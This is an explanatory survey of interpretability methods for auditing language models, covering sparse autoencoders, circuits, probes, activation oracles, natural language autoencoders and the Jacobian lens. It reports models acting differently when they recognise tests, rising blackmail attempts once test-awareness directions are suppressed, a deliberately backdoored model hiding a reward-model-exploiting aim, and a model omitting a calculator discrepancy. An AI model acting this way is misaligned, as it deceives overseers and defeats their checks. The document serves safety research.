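- Monitoring a model while it trains or works. In an example from *Transparency and AGI safety*, the developers of a system meant to run a paperclip factory notice that it is learning about biological weapons, and don't let it run the factory.
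- Finding the cause of a failure that people have already seen. In an exercise that Amodei describes, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools.
- Improving training. A developer could examine a model, change how it is trained and examine it again, as a doctor might scan a patient before and after treatment.
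- Giving other people evidence. Amodei didn't think that truly compelling evidence of danger from autonomous AI existed in 2025, and he expected that if someone found it, they would most likely do so by looking inside a model.

Using interpretability for training can undermine its use for auditing. Suppose Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 until the feature for fake or suspicious content stayed inactive during tests. The model might no longer have represented tests as suspicious, or it might have done so in a way the researchers weren't measuring. Amodei therefore wants developers to treat interpretability like a hidden exam. He says they should be very hesitant to train directly on its results and should avoid consulting it too often during a single training run, because each change they make in response leaks a little information about the exam into the model.

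### Whether better tests would be enough

The evidence on evaluation awareness may show only that developers need more realistic tests. Anthropic tried this with Sonnet 4.5 by having another model reject obviously unrealistic messages in its audits. Evaluation awareness fell by about 25%, and misaligned behaviour rose by only about 5%. This is mildly reassuring, but most of the evaluation awareness remained.

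Evidence from real work is more convincing because there is no test for the model to notice. Anthropic's staff used early versions of Sonnet 4.5 for ordinary programming while another model checked about 10% of its actions. They found no increase in worrying behaviour and no systematic deception. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* adds that the model's scores improved in tests that it couldn't have told apart from normal use. OpenAI ran Astra in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

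This kind of testing may well be enough for common misbehaviour, but rare misbehaviour is harder to catch. If a model does something terrible once in a million tasks, a test of 54,000 tasks has only about a 5% chance of revealing it, but a product that handles ten million tasks a day would produce about ten such cases daily. Some situations also can't be tested for real, such as giving a model a genuine chance to seize control of a data centre.

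Developers can also argue that the starting figure should be lower than 10% because the model was unlikely to be dangerous in the first place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, based partly on experience with earlier models and on how Anthropic trained the current ones. If the starting figure is 1% and the model recognises every test, passing those tests leaves the figure at 1%. That is much better than 10%, but still high for a system with access to a company's entire infrastructure. Some of the confidence in earlier models also came from tests that those models may have recognised. The *Risk Report* lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

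Better tests and interpretability can also support each other. Anthropic weakened patterns inside Sonnet 4.5 and judged the effect by watching what the model did, so it needed good behavioural tests to learn anything from the internals. It also learned something useful about the tests without understanding the whole model.

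## Taking a model apart into features and circuits

Anthropic needed only a small number of features to study evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5. A much more ambitious aim is to list every concept a model represents and work out how those concepts combine to produce its behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team made this its main long-term goal, though its priorities have shifted over the past year, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

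A complete decomposition would be very strong support for the fourth premise, that researchers can read the internals of these models well enough to be useful. One proposal was to check whether each of a model's features is safe. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the plan's assumption that a model's computation consists entirely of such features, although it accepts weaker versions. Researchers would also need to know what the model does with a feature as well as what it represents, because a feature for deception may be active when the model is reading a spy novel.

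### Superposition

Some neurons respond to more than one concept, which makes a model harder to take apart. In 2020, researchers described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress several features into fewer numbers and then recover them. Networks that had to fit five features into two numbers kept only two of them when the features were usually active. When the features were rarely active, the networks kept all five and spaced their directions 72° apart, like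 the corners of a regular pentagon.

To store a feature, the network adds its direction to the running total. To read it, the network takes the dot product of the total with that direction. The directions overlap, so each active feature also affects the readings for the others. A neighbour gets cos 72° = 0.31, and a feature two corners away gets cos 144° = −0.81. With the features numbered in order around the pentagon, the readings are:

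| Reading for | Only feature 1 active | Features 1 and 3 active |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Feature 2 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Feature 3 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Feature 4 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Feature 5 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

If only feature 1 is active, the network can subtract 0.31 from every reading and set anything negative to zero, leaving only feature 1. If features 1 and 3 are both active, the same procedure sets both to zero and leaves only feature 2, which is inactive.

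This works well only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, two or more coincide on about one input in a thousand, compared with 81% of inputs if each is active half the time. Most concepts are rare, and very little text is about both Korean grammar and carburettors, for example. Larger networks also have far more room. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.016.

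In the pentagon, a neuron that measures the horizontal position responds to all five features, so its activity alone doesn't show which feature is present. But a neuron can respond to several features for reasons other than superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. For example, two features could be at right angles to each other but rotated 45° from the two neurons. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though each feature could have its own neuron. In real language models, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported both superposition and neurons with a single clear meaning.

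### Sparse autoencoders

If a model stores its features in superposition, researchers have to recover their directions before they can study anything else. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a simpler network that they train on the model's activations.

They start by recording the vector x at some point in the model for a huge number of tokens. The encoder turns each vector into a much longer list of feature activations, f:

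f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix with one row per feature, b_pre and b_enc are vectors of constants, and g usually sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

Training adjusts the matrices and constants to lower a loss with two parts:

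loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises active features. Researchers would like to penalise the number of active features directly, but that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The classic version penalises the sum of their activations instead. The constant λ sets the trade-off between the two parts. A λ that is too low lets the autoencoder use too many features for each vector, while one that is too high makes it switch off features it needs for accurate reconstruction.

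For the pentagon, an encoder can multiply each of the five readings by 1.45, subtract 0.45 and set negative results to zero. When only feature 1 is active, the encoder outputs 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the others, and the decoder rebuilds the original two numbers. Nobody knows a real model's true features in advance, so after training, a person or another model looks at the text that most strongly activates each feature and proposes a label. Researchers then test the label by turning the feature up or down.

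In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and described the results in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When Anthropic turned this feature up to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to security flaws in code, to flattery and to deception.

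The list of features was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Anthropic found features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of the 34 million features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Amodei later suggested that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic had found at most a few per cent of them. His estimate is a guess, because nobody knows how to count a model's concepts, or whether, for example, "London boroughs" should count as one concept or 32.

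Anthropic's autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. This figure measures how closely the reconstructed activations match the originals, but even a small discrepancy can greatly affect the model's behavior. A harsher test replaces the original activations with the reconstruction and measures how well the model still predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders at a single layer usually made a model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

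The damage is easy to miss because the loss changes so little. By the corrected formula for Chinchilla, cutting training computation a hundredfold raises the loss only from 1.97 to 2.17. Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, replied that he supported measuring the damage this way, but that besides reconstruction, it also matters whether people can explain when each feature is active. An autoencoder could do well on either measure and badly on the other.

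Some of the problems come from the loss itself. One is feature absorption, which Barez and colleagues list among several failure modes. For example, one feature might respond to words beginning with "s" and another to the word "short". When "short" appears, the autoencoder can lower its penalty by activating only the second feature and using it to represent the first letter too. The "s" feature then looks reliable but has an unintended exception. If a feature for deception had similar gaps, an auditor could see that it was inactive and wrongly conclude that the model wasn't being deceptive. Retraining the autoencoder from different random weights can also produce different features, which makes it harder to believe that either set is the one the model itself uses.

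### Tracing a circuit from Dallas to Austin

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. For that, researchers look for a circuit, a set of connected features that together carry out a step of the computation.

Anthropic's best-known example is from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The output doesn't show which, because the answer would be the same either way and the model writes no intermediate steps.

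Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reconstructs its own input, whereas a transcoder uses the input to the feedforward layers to predict their output, so its features can stand in for those layers. Researchers can then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the model's answer. They drop the weak links and group similar features by hand.

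In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for "capital" activated others that favour naming a capital. Together these led to "Austin". The graph also had a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both routes at once.

The graph is only a hypothesis, because Anthropic calculated it in a substitute for the real model. To test it, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with California features from another prompt, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California.

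Anthropic said that its graphs gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The researchers chose those prompts and judged for themselves whether an insight was satisfying. Even a successful graph covers only one prompt and leaves out much of the computation. It also takes the attention shares as given, so it can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why an attention head attended to "Dallas".

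### Tests against simpler methods

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were not in the training examples. The team judged each method by how accurately it classified the requests, not by whether it helped anyone understand the model.

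The autoencoder features were compared with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations and labelled examples. The probe worked almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar requests. No single autoencoder feature did well. A classifier that combined about 20 features could fit the training examples, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap.

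These results contributed to the DeepMind team's later move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, which Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions that sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in a model and steering its behaviour with them.

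The comparison did favour probes, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, still thinks autoencoders are useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 supports this, because the features for fake or suspicious content stood out without anyone training a detector for them. But once a concept has been found, a probe is probably the better tool for monitoring it in millions of conversations.

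### Going back to neurons

Sparse autoencoders are worth training only if their features are much easier to interpret than neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier comparisons were unfair because they used a feedforward layer's compressed output instead of its neurons, which are the entries of the expanded vector inside the layer. Using the neurons themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

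Arora's group tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The parents", where the next verb should be "are", not "is". They measured how strongly the model favoured the right verb and then calculated two scores:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

completeness = (everything except the circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

In the "nothing" baseline, every neuron under study is fixed at its average activation. Suppose the whole model favours "are" by 4 points and the baseline by 0. If the circuit alone favours it by 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit still favours "are" by 0.4, the completeness score is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness score of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

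About 200 of the roughly 460,000 neurons the model computes at each token achieved nearly perfect scores. This shows that a small set of neurons controls the choice of verb, but the scores don't measure whether a person can say what those neurons do.

Arora and colleagues therefore also repeated the Dallas experiment. Their method picked out 257 neurons, and they selected 23 with clear descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched Anthropic's, although the model and the units were different. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of their 50 questions about state capitals, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

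Two such different methods agree, which is some of the best evidence that the Texas step is real. But the simplified circuit includes only 23 of the 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made a much bolder argument. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, had helped produce the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, and he argues that he and his colleagues misread it. In 2019, he and Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that the network was storing "car" there for later neurons to recover, as superposition predicts, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second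 circuit of the predicted kind.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, while 99–100% were in the new version. When he trained smaller versions, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular types, and did not combine unrelated concepts.

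For language models, Cammarata proposes that a neuron's meaning grows like a branch. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron's responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call them unrelated. Neurons in Qwen3-32B can have positive or negative activations, and each side is called a pole. In a preliminary audit of the model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

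In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Comparing that figure with the new audit's 90% exaggerates the change, because the models, tools and standards all differ. In the new audit, "explained" means that a neuron's activations seem to have one main theme, and the result depends on how many weak activations the auditor counts. A neuron for the *Titanic* looks very specific if the auditor examines only its strongest activations, but it also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this dependence and warns against treating the 90% figure as precise.

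### Testing the claim about neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper from Goodfire, used measures that depend less on anyone's judgment of what counts as a theme. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feedforward networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by 2.9%.

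Tigges and colleagues call this effect modest, but Bushnaq's objection applies here too. For Chinchilla, a 2.9% rise in loss would be equivalent to training with less than a fifth of the compute. Although the two models aren't directly comparable, the weak activations may contain a good deal of useful computation.

The paper also tests written descriptions of neurons. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, which a judge model then used to predict the neuron's behaviour. The judge distinguished passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because a random passage is unlikely to contain anything close to the neuron's subject. The description "Colorado" could pass even if the neuron also responded to Utah.

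A more demanding test replaces a neuron's strong activations with the ones the judge predicts from the description. This undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off, so the descriptions capture much of what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. A model might still fail if someone replaced thousands of neurons this way, because the errors could build up. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

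Their figures on weak activations came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that each of 23 open models must keep at each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models, which have no separate experts, though in one family it rose only by a factor of 1.4. The study also found that Goodfire's model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when the count includes an expert that is always on.

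This shows that a larger model can have a cleaner-looking percentage and still be harder to interpret. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, someone explaining one token in the largest Gemma model would have to work through 286,000 labels. The result doesn't contradict Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai has not yet tested.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was involved in questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the tool is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This does not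 show that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions.

Researchers also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. An auditor might therefore be able to read how a model recalls a fact, but probably couldn't remove the fact by deleting one neuron.

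Their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried neurons on safety tasks. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much the same weakness DeepMind had found in autoencoders. But the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately modified. They also helped show how most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge without removing it.

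Superposition may still be important elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the feedforward neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 460,000 neurons across 32 layers write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Cammarata could be right about the neurons and Elhage and colleagues right about the stream, in which case researchers would still need to untangle the signals between layers.

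Other researchers were less impressed by Cammarata's essay than its online admirers were. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, summarises MIT Technology Review's report of their reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

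Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so both can be right. Someone could label nearly every neuron correctly and still not know how thousands of them interact to produce a plan or a lie. Cammarata says it's an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. The first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands is his improved version of InceptionV1, which classifies images.

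## Reading particular concepts from a model's activations

An auditor doesn't need to understand the whole network to check whether a model represents its situation as a possible test. One number computed from the activations could be enough, if it reliably rises when that representation is present. Google DeepMind's interpretability team calls this approach pragmatic interpretability. Researchers use whatever access to the internals solves a defined safety task, without aiming for complete understanding. This approach may be enough to support the fourth premise, that researchers can read the internals well enough to be useful.

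### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation vector by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the activation vector, and researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples. Suppose a model's activations had only two entries, and researchers recorded them for three prompts that mention a test and three ordinary prompts:

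| Prompts | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Mention a test | (3, 2), (4, 1), (5, 3) | (4, 2) |
| Ordinary | (1, 1), (2, 0), (0, 2) | (1, 1) |

Training might produce the weights 2 and 1 and the constant −6.5, which put all six examples on the correct side of 50%. For a new activation of (3, 1), the total is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 − 6.5 = 0.5, so the probe gives a 62% probability that the prompt mentions a test.

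A steering vector is the difference between the two averages, here (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1). Researchers add it to the activations while the model runs. Adding it to the ordinary activation (1, 1) gives (4, 2), and the probe's reading rises from 3% to 97%. That rise proves little, because the researchers moved the activation to where the probe gives high readings. They learn more by checking whether the model then behaves as if someone were testing it.

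A probe may pick up information that the model encodes but doesn't use, as Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, so steering is a useful check on probes. Steering doesn't always work either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made steering vectors for dozens of concepts, using 64 pairs of passages for each, but left out xylophones because that vector didn't make the model talk about them.

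Both methods depend on the quality of their examples. If every prompt that mentions a test is formal and every ordinary one is chatty, the researchers may have built a detector for formal writing. Even with good examples, most alarms can be false when the target is rare. If 100 conversations in a million involve deception, a probe that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The probe can still be very useful, because a slower method then has to check only about 1% of the conversations.

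But an auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong can't train a probe for it, and needs something more open-ended.

### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer written questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) inserted the activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt and added a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They trained the oracle on about a million examples, with tasks that included answering questions about a chatbot's instructions and predicting the words around an activation.

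One of their tests used 20 models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, even though the oracle had not been trained on activations from models like these. On four auditing tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every earlier method that used the models' internals. On three of those tasks, they matched or beat every other method too. On the fourth, having the model complete a text beginning "The secret is" worked better.

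It is hard to tell how much of an oracle's answer comes from the model's own processing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. If so, anyone with the transcript could have answered the same way without looking inside the model.

The question can also suggest an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewording a question could shift the scores of the paper's own oracles by 10%, and that the oracles confidently made things up. The paper's main method doesn't use a question.

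### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training lowers the reconstruction error:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

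The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. It has never seen activations as input, so at first it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente's team at Anthropic therefore first trained both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text behind each activation. They scored reconstructions on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Training on the summaries brought the score to about 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8.

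In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and second in "rabbit". At the end of the first line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and edited its carrots and rhymes to match. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two outputs as a steering vector. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended, although some of the new endings were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat"). This is good evidence that the description had captured a plan, since the model hadn't yet written the second line.

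NLAs also produce false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. They could check only claims about the text. Nobody can directly check whether a model "suspects" something, so the error rate for claims about its thinking is unknown.

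*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to recreate the activation. The name of the wrong Korean chronicle could allow accurate reconstruction quite well, because it still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a reconstruction that depended on the particular wording of a false claim. In Anthropic's tests, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

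Outside researchers have raised a more basic doubt about how useful NLAs are. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. It also cites a finding that publicly released NLAs mostly summarise their input. Such summaries do little to justify the tool's expense if the auditor already has the input.

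Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLAs reveal more than that. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, guess the age group of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, so the activations contained knowledge that the model couldn't report. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen just from reading the text. A stronger model may therefore be enough for an auditor who wants to learn about the writer, but it can't replace the NLA for finding out what Qwen has worked out.

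Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions of how Qwen solved mathematical problems got worse later in training, even though reconstruction kept improving. When they penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Penalising false claims for a short period at the end made the descriptions more accurate without making them vague.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every activation at one layer for a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging nearby activations and describing the average. This helped with content that lasted over many tokens, such as an invented fact, but made secret words harder to find because they showed up mainly at one position.

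### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is much cheaper. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured how a tiny change at one layer affects the vector at the top of the model, both at the same token and at later ones. They then averaged the effect over 1,000 stretches of text:

J = average of (change in final vector / change in activation)

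The result is one matrix per layer. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual last step, which compares the vector with every token in the vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the matrix of vocabulary vectors, and "norm" is a standard rescaling. The lens averages across prompts because a direction might promote "orange" in one prompt only by coincidence. If a small change raises the score for "orange" by 0.3 in one prompt and 0.1 in another but lowers it by 0.1 in a third, its average effect is 0.1. The lens therefore finds words that the activation generally promotes, even if the model is about to output something else.

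For example, Gurnee's team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. When the model was partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". The model wrote only the sentence. In another test, the model had to think of a sport, and the lens showed "soccer". When the researchers swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said it had thought of rugby.

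On six sets of problems with a known intermediate step, the Jacobian lens was better at finding that step than two older methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens applies the model's last step directly to earlier activations, while the tuned lens trains a correction for each layer to predict the final output. The tuned lens often returned the answer instead of the intermediate step, although it is the best of the three at predicting the next token. This shows that a tool can be very good at predicting a model's outputs and bad at showing how the model reaches them.

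Each reading is a list of single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black", and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Some lists make no sense, and readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The word directions active at any one point account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues found that routine processing can bypass these directions, and they warn that a well-practised bad habit might too. They therefore don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring.

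*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, calls the lens limited but useful, mainly as a source of hypotheses about strange behaviour. Anthropic also published a commentary by Neel Nanda, who replicated some of the findings on an open model. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version of the lens in *Circuits Updates*. It groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. These changes make it better at finding intermediate steps.

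Gurnee's team used the lens to gather a second line of evidence on the Sonnet 4.5 blackmail test. They removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" while the model ran. The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model still refused in the great majority of runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail was wrong. This agrees with the conclusion of Anthropic's original audit that evaluation awareness explained only part of the model's good behaviour.

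### Searching for a planted flaw

In the 2025 auditing exercise that Amodei described, teams investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden aim. Its makers had first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score responses during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared, such as including chocolate in recipes. The makers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences without revealing why.

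According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier success on this task depended crucially on access to the training data. In a later version, AI agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. The autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search the documents, so these results are weak evidence that looking inside the model was necessary.

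The 2026 repeat was a better test. Fraser-Taliente's team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the same model with different combinations of tools. They trained both the NLA and a new sparse autoencoder only on generic text. To succeed, the agent had to show that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, ran the NLA on the response and found descriptions mentioning "known reward model biases".

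Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data, while sparse autoencoders helped in neither case. But when agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, they found the Oxford study almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and an NLA did not help.

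Reading the model's internals added something that talking to it could not, but a well-aimed search of the data worked just as well. NLAs are therefore most valuable to auditors who can't see the data or don't know where to look in it. The flaw also suited the method unusually well, because the model had learned it from documents that named and explained it. A harmful habit that the model can't put into words might never appear in an NLA's description. Even in this case, NLAs did not significantly increase the number of individual habits that agents found, and an NLA for a later layer did not mention reward models.

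The Jacobian lens gave a similar result on the same model. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even for unrelated requests such as "What is 17 times 23?", and neither appeared for a comparison model without the flaw. The logit lens showed neither word. The researchers already knew which words to look for, so their task was easier than the agents'. Someone who didn't know might not have picked them out from ordinary words in the list, like "assistant" and "chat".

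### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

When researchers audit a real model, they have no known answer to check their findings against. While preparing to release Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had written in English about drinking vodka late at night. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

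This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. Anyone could see the Russian replies, and the champagne test didn't require access to the model's internals either. The NLA gave the researchers a good guess about where to look, which they then confirmed by ordinary means.

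The Jacobian lens missed part of this. Gurnee and colleagues gave an auditing agent 18 claims about six transcripts, mostly from the Opus 4.6 study. On four transcripts, the agent did about as well with the lens as with an NLA. On the Russian one, it scored 6.0 out of 10 with the lens and 9.9 with an NLA, partly because the lens showed nothing specifically Russian before "vodka". The comparison favours NLAs because the correct answers came from the NLA study, but in this case the champagne test suggests that the NLA was right.

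In a second case, Anthropic rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The transcript showed this behaviour but not its cause. The model could have planned to deceive the user, or it could have relied on an answer it had already worked out. NLA descriptions pointed to the second explanation, and referred to deception only at the moment when the model gave its answer. A circuit analysis also found that the model had computed 491 in advance and relied on it more heavily than on the calculator's result. Knowing the cause is useful because a developer would fix the two problems differently.

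The audit also looked for evaluation awareness that the model didn't mention. For each transcript, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from the model's responses and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the NLA descriptions indicated a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its text.

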